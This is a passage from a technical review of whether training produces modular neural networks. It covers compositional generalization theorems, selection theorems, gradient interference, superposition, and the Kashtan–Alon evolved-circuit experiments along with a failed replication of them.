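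Schug and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and zero training loss, the student recovers the teacher's modules up to a linear transformation and then generalizes to any combination of them. The number of combinations needed in training grows linearly with the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. The theorem requires that every module appear in some training task, that no group of modules appear only in isolation from the rest, and that the student not have too much spare capacity.

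The ban on isolated groups corresponds to the connected paths in the two-digit task. Suppose modules 1 and 2 only appear together, and so do modules 3 and 4. If two hidden units have the same output weight, a student can swap the roles of those units in modules 1 and 2 but not in modules 3 and 4. The swap doesn't change the student's output on any training task, because the units still match within each group. But a new task that combines module 1 with module 3 adds together weights that belong to different units, so the output is wrong.

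The limit on capacity prevents the student from acting as a lookup table. With more modules than training tasks, it could devote one module to each task, fit all of them perfectly and learn nothing about what they share. Schug and colleagues note that modular architectures are typically expressive enough to collapse in this way, and often do. A modular architecture can therefore still learn an entangled solution. Similarly, Béna and Goodman found that clustered wiring does not guarantee specialized clusters.

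Because the student's modules match the teacher's only up to a linear transformation, one of them could be Θ<sup>(1)</sup> + Θ<sup>(2)</sup> and another Θ<sup>(1)</sup> − Θ<sup>(2)</sup>. The student can mix these to get either of the teacher's modules, so it solves every task, but deleting one of them would damage its performance both on tasks that use Θ<sup>(1)</sup> and on tasks that use Θ<sup>(2)</sup>. A student can therefore generalize perfectly without a separate part for each of the teacher's modules. Saha and colleagues dealt with the same ambiguity when they rotated a network's activity before looking for parts.

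In the experiments, the hypernetworks generalized to new combinations from finite data when the theorem's conditions held, but neither of the two non-modular architectures tested did.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies the idea of identification to language models. It gives conditions under which training data determine the skills behind a set of reasoning problems and the mechanisms that select and pass on intermediate results. These conditions are sufficient to identify the structure of the process that generated the data, up to relabelling. However, a language model might reproduce the outputs of that process accurately but compute them in a different way.

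### Plain networks with broad data

Two members of that team later dropped the requirement that the student be modular. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The tasks came from the same kind of teacher, but this time the network received a description of the task along with the input, and they withheld many combinations of modules from training.

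Performance on the withheld tasks improved as the total number of tasks grew, including in a series of runs where training covered between 0.1 and 1 percent of all tasks. The researchers counted a network as successful when its outputs accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in the correct answers (R² above 0.95). The number of training tasks needed to reach this level grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough data, larger networks did better, even though they can also memorize more. With 16 modules combined three at a time, the networks reached an R² of at least 0.95 on withheld tasks under all six ways of describing a task, which ranged from a list of the modules to a few worked examples.

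This is very different from the result in *Complexity Induction*, where a network trained on ten combinations of colour and shape got none of the others right under standard labels. The setups differ in many respects, including how they label answers, so breadth of data may not be the whole explanation. But breadth did matter within Redhardt and colleagues' experiments. Networks did worse when some module was missing from all the training tasks, or when a group of modules appeared only in isolation. Generalization also suffered noticeably when a few modules were rare, though not when a few were much more common than the rest. The researchers suggest that a network can simply memorize the few tasks in which a rare module appears.

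They also proved that the requirement to leave no group isolated applies to any student, including a plain perceptron. If the training tasks leave a group isolated, several different teachers agree on every training task but disagree on other tasks, so no student can be sure of matching the right teacher. The 82 digit pairs failed for the same reason.

The perceptron's architecture doesn't force it to factor the tasks, and a large enough perceptron could memorize its training tasks and give arbitrary answers elsewhere. Redhardt and colleagues argue that it generalized because the general solution needs far fewer neurons than memorization. They proved that a perceptron can imitate any such teacher to within an error ε with on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons, where M is the number of modules, so for a given accuracy its size grows only linearly with M. Memorizing every combination of modules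 takes exponentially more neurons. For example, there are 906,192 ways to choose 6 modules out of 32.

The comparison is somewhat generous, because a network can reach zero training loss by memorizing only the tasks in its training set. With 1,000 training tasks and 32 modules, it would still have to memorize about thirty times as many functions as there are modules, so the general solution may well be much smaller. But that helps only if training tends to find small solutions, and Redhardt and colleagues say it is an open question when gradient descent is guaranteed to find this one. As with the two-digit table, the data determine the unseen answers only when combined with an inductive bias.

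The researchers also trained a linear decoder to estimate each module's strength in the current task from a weighted sum of hidden-unit activity. It worked well in networks that generalized, with R² between 0.90 and 0.99 on withheld tasks. Its accuracy closely tracked how well a network generalized, even when the task description listed the modules outright. In networks that failed to generalize, that information was present in the input but was lost in the deeper layers.

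However, a linear decoder doesn't show that the network has separate parts. The weighted sums for all 16 modules could use the same neurons, and a signal that indicates which modules a task involves isn't itself a mechanism that performs those modules' computations. Showing that the network has separate parts would require an ablation test like the one Saha and colleagues ran.

Redhardt and colleagues found a weaker link in four image generators, which they tested on families of prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Families whose components were easier to decode also had higher success rates, with R² between 0.49 and 0.76 depending on the generator. This is a correlation across prompts, and some prompts may be harder both to decode and to draw.

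*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about images. Separate experiments varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the coverage of combinations, and found that generalization depended on diversity rather than quantity. According to Uselis and colleagues, wider coverage of combinations forces models towards an additive representation, in which a red square is the sum of a pattern for "red" and a pattern for "square". This is f(a) + g(b) again, now inside the network. It is probably the clearest sign that broad data can shape a network's internal workings as well as its answers. But the two patterns may still spread over the same units, so a network can have an additive representation without having separate parts for colour and shape.

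### Theorems that start from good performance

Selection theorems instead assume good performance on a broad range of tasks and place few or no restrictions on the architecture.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They show that if an agent makes good decisions under a wide range of shifts in its environment, one can recover a causal model of the environment from those decisions. For example, a forecaster who relies on a barometer does well until someone starts turning the needle by hand. To do well on those days too, the forecaster must make decisions that reflect that air pressure moves the needle and that moving the needle does not change the weather.

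The theorem assumes good performance under shifts, which training measures only if someone introduces shifts during training. So the theorem shows what a robust agent must know, but not that training on narrow data produces robust agents. It also doesn't show that the agent stores each cause and effect in a separate part, because an observer could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's behaviour.

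*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and it has a result specifically about modularity. Each test names a sequence of actions and an event that may follow them, and the agent bets for or against the event. The agent's regret on a test is one minus the ratio of its chance of winning to the best available chance. For example, if the event has a probability of 0.75, betting for it wins 75 percent of the time and betting against it wins 25 percent, so an agent that always bets against it has a regret of 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 2/3.

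The agent bets on the basis of its memory, which summarizes its history so far. A summary can lose a distinction that matters, by being identical after two histories that call for opposite bets. Nayebi's Corollary 3 limits how often this happens:

$$q_i \;\le\; \frac{2\delta}{p_i\,c(\gamma)} \qquad\text{where}\qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

- The tests fall into non-overlapping blocks, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that a randomly drawn test comes from block i.
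- γ, a number between 0 and ½, sets how clear-cut a disagreement has to be before it counts. The event must have a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other.
- c(γ) is the regret from making the wrong bet for certain on a test that only just meets this standard.
- δ is the agent's average regret over random tests and random pairs of histories that end in the same observation.
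- q<sub>i</sub> is the rate of lost distinctions in block i. We draw a pair of histories and a test from the block at random, and q<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the memory is the same after both histories although the test clearly calls for opposite bets.

The bound follows because an agent whose memory is the same after two histories bets for the event with the same probability after both. If it bets wrongly with probability w after one history, it bets wrongly with probability 1 − w after the other, so its average probability of betting wrongly is one half. Each lost distinction therefore causes an average regret of at least c(γ)/2, and the regret within block i is at least q<sub>i</sub>c(γ)/2. Block i makes up a share p<sub>i</sub> of the tests, so δ must be at least p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>c(γ)/2, and rearranging this gives the bound.

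Suppose γ = 0.25, so c(γ) is 2/3, and the agent's average regret δ is 0.01. If block i makes up half of the tests, q<sub>i</sub> is at most 0.02/(0.5 × 2/3) = 0.06, so the memory keeps nearly all the distinctions that matter. If the block makes up 1 percent of the tests, the bound is 3, which doesn't constrain a probability. The agent could ignore that block and bet by coin toss, adding at most 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005 to its average regret. At this level of regret, the bound constrains q<sub>i</sub> only if the block makes up more than 3 percent of the tests. Something similar happened to the rare modules in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments.

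Nayebi calls the conclusion "informational modularity", but the corollary doesn't show that the memory has separate parts. Suppose one block of tests concerns a lamp in the left room and the other a lamp in the right room. A memory with one switch for each lamp keeps every distinction, and so does a single dial with four positions, one for each combination of on and off, arranged in any order. Both memories have q<sub>i</sub> = 0 in both blocks, but only the switches are modular. An unorganized, complete recording of the agent's history would also satisfy the bound.

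The blocks need not reflect any structure in the world. The corollary requires only that they don't overlap and that each contains some clear-cut tests, so the same inequality would hold if we sorted the tests into blocks alphabetically. Another of Nayebi's corollaries adds the assumption that agents store no unnecessary distinctions, and concludes that the memories of any two sufficiently good agents match up to relabelling. But the two switches and the dial also match in this sense, so such a match does not show that a memory is modular. The paper's discussion presents modular decomposition as a consequence of task demands, but the first corollary supports only the claim that broad tasks force a memory to keep the information that each substantial block of tests requires.

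### When needing fewer examples can matter

Modular networks may also need fewer examples. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared modular and non-modular networks on modular tasks. In their theoretical model, the number of examples a non-modular network needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the task, while the number a modular network needs doesn't depend on the dimension. The dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities in the task's input. The digit tasks have a similar gap, since a table for six digits has a million entries to fill but a sum needs as few as 55 examples.

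Boopathy and colleagues also designed a learning rule to help the modules learn their roles. A modular architecture reduces the number of training examples needed only if the student learns how to divide the task, and a student that devotes one module to each training task gets no reduction.

The theory compares architectures chosen in advance, whereas gradient training adjusts a single network, so the advantage can affect a training run only if it appears in individual steps. In single-pass training on the six-digit task, a network can either store an answer to a whole combination or adjust a shared value such as f(3). The stored answer helps only when the same six digits come up again, which happens once in a million examples. Adjusting f(3) affects every example whose first digit is 3, which is one in ten. If the errors on those examples point in the same direction, the average gradient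 favours the shared value by a factor of around 100,000. Training then selects directly for success on fresh examples from the training distribution.

The effect is much weaker when there are few combinations and training repeats them. In the two-digit task with 80 training pairs, each pass corrects f(3) on eight pairs and each stored answer on only one. The shared values therefore improve faster at first, but the stored answers can catch up. Once the loss reaches zero, the gradient disappears, even if the network has factored some of the pairs and memorized the rest. So the saving in examples matters most when there are too many combinations for training to get through, as is surely the case for text.

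Even then, training favours reuse, and a network can reuse f and g without computing them in separate units. Suppose one hidden unit holds 2f(a) − g(b) and another holds 2g(b) − f(a). Their sum is f(a) + g(b), so the network is right on all 100 pairs, including any missing from training. Disabling either unit disrupts the contributions of both digits, yet no set of training pairs gives this network a higher loss than one with f in one unit and g in the other.

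## Interference between tasks learned together

The network with mixed hidden units can fit the data as well as a modular one, but it may be harder to train. If one unit contributes to both f and g, an update that improves f can worsen g, which is called interference. Unlike errors on missing digit pairs, interference raises the loss on the training examples, so training can respond to it. It is less clear that training does so by forming separate parts.

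### How a step on one task changes another

Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses on two tasks, and g₁ and g₂ their gradients at the current parameters θ. A step on task 1 alone moves the parameters by −ηg₁. If the step is small, the change in task 2's loss is the slope of L₂ along each parameter times the distance moved, added up over all parameters:

$$L_2(\theta-\eta g_1)-L_2(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\, g_1\cdot g_2$$

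The dot product g₁·g₂ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tasks' gradients. If it is positive, training on task 1 also helps task 2, and if it is negative, the tasks interfere.

Suppose a network has two parameters, the task gradients are g₁ = (1, 0.5) and g₂ = (−0.8, 1), and the learning rate is η = 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, so a step on task 1 raises task 2's loss by about 0.03 and lowers task 1's loss by about 0.125. If each task instead has its own two parameters, the gradients become (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.8, 1). Their dot product is zero, and a step on one task does not change the other task's loss.

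Giving each task its own parameters also prevents training on one task from helping the other. If g₂ had been (0.8, 1), a step on task 1 would have lowered task 2's loss by 0.13 with shared parameters, but would not have changed it with separate ones.

In the original example, the two gradients conflict on the first parameter and agree on the second. We can therefore compare three arrangements when a single step uses both tasks at once:

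| Arrangement | Approximate fall in total loss |
|---|---|
| Both parameters shared | 0.229 |
| Both parameters separate | 0.289 |
| First separate, second shared | 0.389 |

The comparison slightly favours separation, because a separate copy is an extra parameter to adjust. But the best arrangement is mixed, with separate parameters where the gradients conflict and shared parameters where they agree, so the calculation gives no general reason to have one module per task.

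### When interference affects the finished network

If a network has enough capacity to solve both tasks perfectly, the gradients of both tasks are zero at that solution, so the tasks don't interfere there, however entangled the network is.

When capacity is short, however, separating the tasks can lower the final training loss, so training can select for separation directly. Suppose both tasks depend on a single parameter w, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The total loss is lowest at w = 0, where it equals 2. The gradients there are −2 and +2, so they cancel and training stops. Giving each task its own parameter would allow a total loss of zero.

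When a network has ample capacity, interference between tasks can matter only by affecting how fast the network learns. This can produce modules only if a single network contains both mixed and separate routes to the answer, and the separate routes reduce the error first.

The gradient of L₁ + L₂ has no term for interference. It points along the steepest slope of the total, whether or not the two losses conflict. A small correction appears, however, when training takes a step on one task and then a step on the other. The first step slightly changes the gradient that the second step uses. Averaged over the two possible orders, and ignoring smaller terms, the pair of steps moves the parameters by

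$$-\eta\,(g_1+g_2)\;+\;\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

The second term moves the network towards settings where g₁·g₂ is larger, so training in random order acts against interference. The effect is usually weak. With η = 0.001, the second term's coefficient is 2,000 times smaller than the first's. The second term also doesn't specifically favour modules, because giving the tasks separate parameters only raises a negative product to zero, while sharing parameters on which the gradients agree makes it positive.

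### Identifying and locating objects

Early experiments on this subject came from research on vision. Primate brains identify objects and process spatial information in different pathways. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, asked whether this division has a computational advantage. They trained small networks to identify which shape appeared in a grid and where it was. In some networks, every hidden unit connected to all the outputs. In others, they split the hidden units into one group for shape and another for location.

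A hidden unit that feeds both kinds of output receives an error signal from each, and its incoming weights change according to the sum. If less activity would improve the shape outputs and more would improve the location outputs, the two signals partly cancel. A split network avoids this, but splitting improved performance only in some circumstances, and each group needed enough units for its own task. A bad split can leave one group with too few units and the other with more than it needs.

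These researchers chose the split themselves, so the experiment shows that modules can help on the training task, but not whether training would produce them. In later simulations of evolution, the same advantage was enough for modular networks to evolve, though the researcher who ran them warned that drawing reliable conclusions from such simulations was difficult.

In 1991, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto trained several networks together on the "what" and "where" tasks, with a gating network that determined how much each one contributed to the answer. The networks that did best on an example learned most from it, so small initial differences grew. Different networks ended up with different tasks, and each task tended to go to the network whose structure suited it. Gradient training allocated the tasks, but the designers had supplied both the separate networks and the competition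 between them. Jacobs and colleagues also pointed out that there are usually many ways to divide a function, so a different modular architecture may produce a different division.

### Many tasks in one network

A stronger test starts with a network that has no built-in parts. In 2019, a team of neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 cognitive tasks, such as pointing towards a stimulus, pointing away from it, or comparing two stimuli after a delay. They presented examples of all the tasks in random order, with an input that indicated the current task. They then measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in each task, and grouped units that had similar patterns of variation across tasks.

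In the main example network, the units fell into about 15 clusters. Disabling one cluster mainly harmed the tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Another cluster was active during comparisons, whether or not they relied on memory. The clusters therefore corresponded to processes shared by several tasks rather than to individual tasks.

The number of clusters depended heavily on the type of unit. The team trained 256 versions of the network with different settings. Among those that learned all 20 tasks, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the minimum and maximum the method allowed. More than 80 percent of networks with softplus or ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, had more than five clusters. About 80 percent of those with tanh or rectified tanh units had only two. All these networks learned the same 20 tasks, so any conflict between the tasks was not enough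 on its own to produce clusters of units.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied what such clusters compute, using 15 similar tasks. A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern of activity that carries out a particular computation. For example, several tasks required the network to remember a direction, which it did by settling at one point on a ring of stable states, where each point stood for a direction. The different memory tasks used the same ring.

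Disabling a cluster of units damaged the motif it supported and left others largely intact. One cluster mattered only for tasks with a delayed response, and even in those tasks, removing it barely affected activity while the stimulus was present. Motifs that could interfere with each other tended to occupy perpendicular directions of activity. In networks whose units can't have negative activity, these directions lined up with individual units, partly because the training also penalized activity. Tanh networks had similar clusters, but in combinations of units rather than individual ones. This fits what Saha and colleagues found when they rotated the activity of such networks. It does not obviously explain the earlier result for rectified tanh units, whose activity can't be negative either.

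A shortage of units does not fully explain why the networks trained by Driscoll and colleagues shared motifs. The researchers had expected that it might be the cause, so they trained networks nearly ten times larger, without the usual noise, and these still shared motifs. The researchers suggest that sharing reflects the subtasks that the tasks have in common, and that the way gradient descent learns may contribute.

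The shared motifs also made a new task easier to learn. The researchers trained a network on all the tasks except one, which required remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite direction. They then froze the network and trained only the weights from a new input that indicated this task. The network learned the task quickly. Pretraining on just two tasks that together contained the right motifs worked about as well. Without the motif for responding in the opposite direction, the network learned the task much more slowly or not at all.

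Networks trained on economic choices show a similar mixture of sharing and separation. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five choice tasks. The networks used largely overlapping directions of activity for four of the tasks and a nearly perpendicular set for the fifth. The paper attributes this difference to the fifth task's need for memory, since it presented the options one after another. Perpendicular activity can reduce interference, but it does not require separate units.

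None of these results shows that conflicting gradients caused the separation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the gradients directly in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They compared ordinary recurrent networks with networks in which all of a unit's outgoing recurrent connections must have the same sign, as is roughly true of biological neurons. Both kinds learned the 20-task benchmark equally well, but the constrained networks had more modular connections.

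In a separate experiment, with four tasks presented one after another, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between gradients (g₁·g₂ divided by the product of their lengths). In the constrained networks, the similarity was high for tasks that required the same response and near zero for tasks that required opposite responses. In ordinary networks, it was about the same in both cases, so plain gradient training did not give the opposing tasks separate directions. On the 20-task benchmark, lower modularity did not reduce accuracy.

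### Limited capacity

If interference affects the final loss only when a network has too little capacity, small networks should specialize more than large ones. Béna and Goodman tested this in their two-part network for recognizing pairs of digits by varying the number of neurons in each part, the number of connections between the parts, and how often the two digits were equal.

When both parts received both digits, specialization depended mainly on the parts' size and appeared once each was too small to identify both digits by itself. When each part received only its own digit, the number of connections between them mattered most, because one part could learn about the other's digit only through those connections. When the two digits were often equal, this prevented specialization, because one digit revealed much about the other. Using letters from a different set for each part strengthened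 specialization.

Specialization also depended on how the network produced its answer. It was weaker when the parts had separate outputs and the network used the more confident one. One part then often made all the decisions, so it had to identify both digits. When the parts shared an output, they specialized more, even under less extreme limits.

These experiments support the prediction about capacity, but they don't isolate the effect of interference. If one part is too small to identify both digits, the other part has to identify one of them, even if the gradients for the two digits never conflict.

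It is hard to say whether large models are short of capacity in this sense, because a language model has a huge number of parameters but also learns from text on a huge number of subjects. Many such models contain mixture-of-experts layers, which send each piece of input to a few of many blocks provided by the designers, much as the gating network of Jacobs and colleagues did. *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) points out that methods for spreading work evenly across the blocks can prevent them from specializing. It also notes that training a classifier on many categories helps prevent overfitting. Separating out a few categories gives up this benefit, which makes it harder to gain accuracy by narrowing a network to them.

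### Shared pathways learn faster

When different tasks produce similar gradients, training can favour parts that the tasks share. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked this out exactly for a simplified network. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, and gates switch some pathways on or off for each example. The network has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. Each task connects one input group to one output group, giving M² routes that all require the same mapping.

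The network could give each route its own hidden pathway, or send several routes through the same one. Let P be the number of routes that share a hidden pathway, from 1 for no sharing to M² for complete sharing. If training includes every route, the weights grow according to

$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt}=\frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\,B_2B_1\left[S-B_2B_1^2D\right]\qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt}=\frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\left[S-B_2B_1^2D\right]$$

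- B₁ is the strength of one component of the mapping in the input and output weights, and B₂ is its strength in the hidden weights.
- S measures how strongly the inputs and correct outputs vary together along that component, and D measures how much the inputs vary along it.
- τ sets the time scale. The expression in square brackets is the remaining error, which is zero when the component is fully learned.

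If M = 10, both factors in front are 1/100 for dedicated pathways, compared with 1/10 and 1 for a completely shared pathway. With equal weights, the shared pathway's outer layers therefore learn 10 times as fast as a dedicated pathway's, and its hidden layer learns 100 times as fast.

This also follows from the gradient product. All 100 routes require the same mapping, so their gradients on the shared hidden weights point the same way and add up. A dedicated pathway receives a gradient only from its own route. In a network with both kinds, the shared pathway removes most of the error before the dedicated ones have grown much, leaving them little gradient. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race between pathways.

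The outcome of the race also determined how the network handled routes that were absent from training. With M = 10, shared pathways reliably dominated once training included about 40 percent of the output groups for each input group, and the network then worked on the untrained routes too. The threshold was similar with real images. One experiment combined 100 transformations of handwritten digits with 100 transformations of the correct outputs to make 10,000 tasks. Training on about 40 percent of them was enough for the network to do as well on the rest.

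This required small starting weights. With large ones, the network still fitted the trained routes perfectly, but it used different internal representations for different input groups and failed on the untrained routes. Large random weights provide enough varied activity to fit the training data, so training hardly changes the internal representations.

The race works against giving every task its own module, but it can produce a module for a subtask that many tasks share. In this network, the shared pathway computes the mapping, while the gates determine where its input comes from and where its output goes. This is probably the best available explanation for the shared motifs in Driscoll and colleagues' networks. It is also a concrete case of indirect selection, because agreement between gradients favours the shared pathway during training, and success on unseen routes is a by-product.

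However, Saxe and colleagues set the gates themselves, so training didn't have to discover the routing. They also chose tasks with identical mappings and used the gates to shut out irrelevant inputs, making conditions about as favourable to sharing as possible. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that training feedforward networks without such gates on several tasks led to abstract representations that helped with new tasks. But, like the additive representations that Uselis and colleagues describe, these don't show that the network has separate parts.

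### Several features in one unit

Unrelated computations may also end up in the same units. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a particular word. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by using overlapping combinations of units. This works well when few features are active at once.

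We can see why with two features and one hidden unit. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has to reproduce both. If the unit stores only the first feature, the best guess for the second is always p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p).

Alternatively, the unit can hold the first feature minus the second. One output gives the unit's value when it is positive, and the other gives its absolute value when it is negative. Both outputs are right unless both features are active. When both are active, the unit holds 1 − 1 = 0, so both outputs are 0 instead of 1 and the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p².

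Sharing gives a lower average error whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05, the average error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 without it. As features become rarer, the error from sharing falls with the square of p, while the error from leaving a feature out falls only in proportion to p.

Training can therefore directly favour a unit whose removal would damage two unrelated features. Interference does little to prevent this, because it occurs only on examples where both features are active. Training should favour separate units most strongly for computations that the network often needs at the same time. If a network handles chemistry questions and French verse on different occasions, it can use the same units for both with little interference.

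### Are independent parts easier to train?

In the discussion of the AI Safety Camp team's *Selection Theorems* posts, a reader proposed a more general reason for modules. He argued that training several small networks should be easier than training one large one, because the number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A modular solution should therefore be easier to find when a task divides into independent parts.

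A blind search over twenty on/off parameters may have to try all 1,048,576 settings. If the parameters form two independent groups of ten that can be tested separately, the search needs at most 2,048 trials, 1,024 for each group.

A member of the team replied that the optimizer can't test the groups separately, because it has only the joint loss. If one module works well and another works badly, the optimizer may make the good one worse. The blind search then gains nothing from the two groups being independent. If the only information is whether all twenty parameters are right, the search may still take over a million trials.

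The reply is less convincing for gradient descent, which calculates a separate slope for each parameter. If the joint loss is the sum of a loss for f(a) and a loss for g(b), and the two parts share no parameters, the gradient for each part is the same as if we trained that part alone.

In the two-digit task, however, the loss depends on the sum f(a) + g(b), so an error in one function can disturb the other. Suppose f(3) is right and g(7) is too low by 2. With a squared-error loss and η = 0.1, a step on (3, 7) raises both by 0.4, which leaves f(3) too high by 0.4. Over many pairs, much of this damage cancels. If all pairs appear equally often, errors in g push every value of f by the same amount on average, which harmlessly moves a constant between f and g. If some pairs are missing, the cancellation is incomplete, and a correct value can become wrong for a while before it recovers.

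Another reply raised a more basic difficulty. The proposal compares networks that are already divided with networks that aren't, but doesn't explain how training would turn one into the other. The first respondent suggested that as networks grow, the interactions between parameters might become so hard to tune that the optimizer could succeed only by setting many of them to zero. Larger networks should then be more modular, which he thought would be easy to test. But larger networks are often easier to train than small ones, since extra parameters give gradient descent more ways to lower the loss, so it is doubtful that the difficulty grows with size as his suggestion requires.

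## Goals that change during training

In most of the experiments so far, the goal stayed the same throughout training. If the goal changes partway through, questions that were out of distribution before the change can become training examples after it. The training loss then depends on how quickly the network adapts, and quick adaptation is one of the main benefits people expect from modules.

Suppose the two-digit task alternates between f(a) + g(b) and f(a) − g(b), and the network gets no signal of which one applies. A modular network can handle each switch by flipping the sign of one weight, the one that multiplies g(b). A lookup table has to relearn every answer for which g(b) isn't zero.

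By the invariance proof, training on one goal still can't favour a structure because it would make the next goal easier to learn. But training on each new goal starts from the parameters left by the previous one, and over many switches these starting points can drift towards settings that adapt easily. In simulated evolution, competition between lineages also favours those that adapt fastest, but in a gradient run this drift is the only way to favour adaptability.

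### Circuits evolved for alternating goals

The best-known evidence comes from the 2005 simulations by Kashtan and Alon. They proposed that goals in nature often keep the same subtasks but combine them in different ways, and called these modularly varying goals. In one experiment they evolved logic circuits from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The circuits had four on/off inputs, and the goal alternated between

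$$G_1=(X\ \text{XOR}\ Y)\ \text{AND}\ (Z\ \text{XOR}\ W)\qquad G_2=(X\ \text{XOR}\ Y)\ \text{OR}\ (Z\ \text{XOR}\ W)$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The goals disagree on 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal gets half the answers wrong just after the goal switches.

Circuits evolved under a fixed goal worked but had no clear modules. When the goal changed every 20 generations, the circuits evolved one module for each XOR and a third that combined the results. They also reached a given level of performance much sooner than circuits evolved under a fixed goal.

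The other experiment used small neural networks and the eight-pixel retina. L means that the four pixels on the left match one of a set of patterns, and R means the same for the right. Networks that evolved for "L and R" alone were not modular. Kashtan and Alon reported that when the goal alternated between "L and R" and "L or R", the networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined them. Only the final part had to change when the goal switched.

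Kashtan and Alon suggested that changing goals guide a population to a region where good designs for each goal lie close together, and that this region seems to correspond to modular networks. The first claim is easy to accept, because designs that need many mutations at each switch lose out to designs that need few. The second claim, which is the important one for modularity, doesn't follow from the first.

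Modularity also seems to last only while the goals keep changing. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* reports that in simulated evolution under a fixed goal, even designs that start out modular quickly lose their modularity. This happens because so many mutations connect one module to another that at least one of them almost always improves performance.

### New goals built from familiar parts

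Alternating between two goals can only show that a population adapts well to familiar changes. *Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) tested new ones. They evolved logic circuits for 100,000 generations under goals that sometimes replaced an XOR with its opposite, EQ, which is true when the inputs are equal. After a few thousand generations, the circuits often adapted to a familiar goal in one generation, usually through one or two mutations. Circuits evolved under a fixed goal took about twelve times as many generations and five times as many mutations.

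For the new goals, the researchers needed to define what counts as the same kind of goal. They chose all functions of the form

$$u(x,y,w,z)=f\big(g(x,y),\,h(w,z)\big)$$

where f, g and h are any functions of two on/off inputs. Only 520 of the 65,536 functions of four on/off inputs have this form. The researchers drew 20 new goals from this family by replacing one of the three parts with a function that the circuits had never met, such as AND or NOR. The circuits with a history of changing goals adapted faster. In mixed populations that started with half of each kind, their descendants took over in about 70 percent of runs. When the new goal was a new combination of familiar parts, the figure was about 75 percent. With goals chosen at random from outside the family, neither kind had an advantage.

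The circuits' structure fits this pattern. The median effect of a mutation on modules other than its own was 0.01 after changing goals and 0.04 after a fixed goal. Its effect on its own module was slightly larger after changing goals, at 0.14 compared with 0.12. Mutations therefore mostly affected the module they occurred in.

Parter and colleagues got weaker results with RNA molecules that evolved to fold into target shapes. A history of changing goals helped when a new target combined familiar parts, but made no significant difference when one part was new. The RNA model is also a poorer test of what produces modules, because any molecule that folds into the target shape has that shape's separate parts.

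Quick adaptation is not necessarily a sign of modularity. Alternating between two randomly chosen goals usually produced no design that could adapt to both. But for some pairs of unrelated goals, good solutions happened to lie only a few mutations apart. Populations that alternated between such goals learned to switch quickly without becoming modular. They retained a memory of goals they had already met but generally did very poorly on new ones.

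The adaptable circuits usually had more gates than the best circuits for a single goal. When the researchers kept the goal fixed and slightly penalized circuits with more than ten gates, a measure of readiness for new goals fell sharply within a few tens of generations.

### A replication that mostly failed

In 2022, the AI Safety Camp team tried to reproduce the retina result. Their networks were equally non-modular whether the goal was fixed or alternated between "L and R" and "L or R". The outcome was the same across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and ways of selecting parents. They didn't try the logic circuits, and their selection procedure was simpler than the original one. They argued that these differences shouldn't matter if changing goals are as general a cause of modularity as proposed. That is reasonable, but the effect could be real and still depend on such details.

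The team argued that repeating one switch favours whatever network is best at that switch, which need not be a modular one. The retina has 256 possible pictures, and an entangled network could store a table that scores each picture 2 if it contains both objects, 1 if it contains one, and 0 if it contains neither. A final unit outputs yes when the score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 the network computes "L and R", and with a threshold of 0.5 it computes "L or R". No part of the table is specific to the left or right side, yet each switch requires changing only the threshold, and a modular network couldn't switch with fewer changes.

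The networks differ in how much they have to relearn when the goal changes to "L but not R". If half of the 16 patterns on each side count as objects, 64 pictures contain only a left object and 64 contain only a right object. The table gives all 128 the same score, so the entangled network has to relearn at least 64 entries, while the modular network still has to change only its final part. But a population that alternates between "and" and "or" never encounters this goal, so the modular network gains nothing from needing fewer changes.

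The team also considered a simpler explanation, that their evolutionary algorithm couldn't find modular networks at all. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, other researchers evolved modular networks for the same retina task under a fixed goal by adding a cost on connections. These networks adapted faster than non-modular ones to a single switch from "and" to "or". That result fits the team's explanation, because the networks had no chance to become tuned to a switch that happened only once, but it doesn't show why the team's own networks lacked modules.

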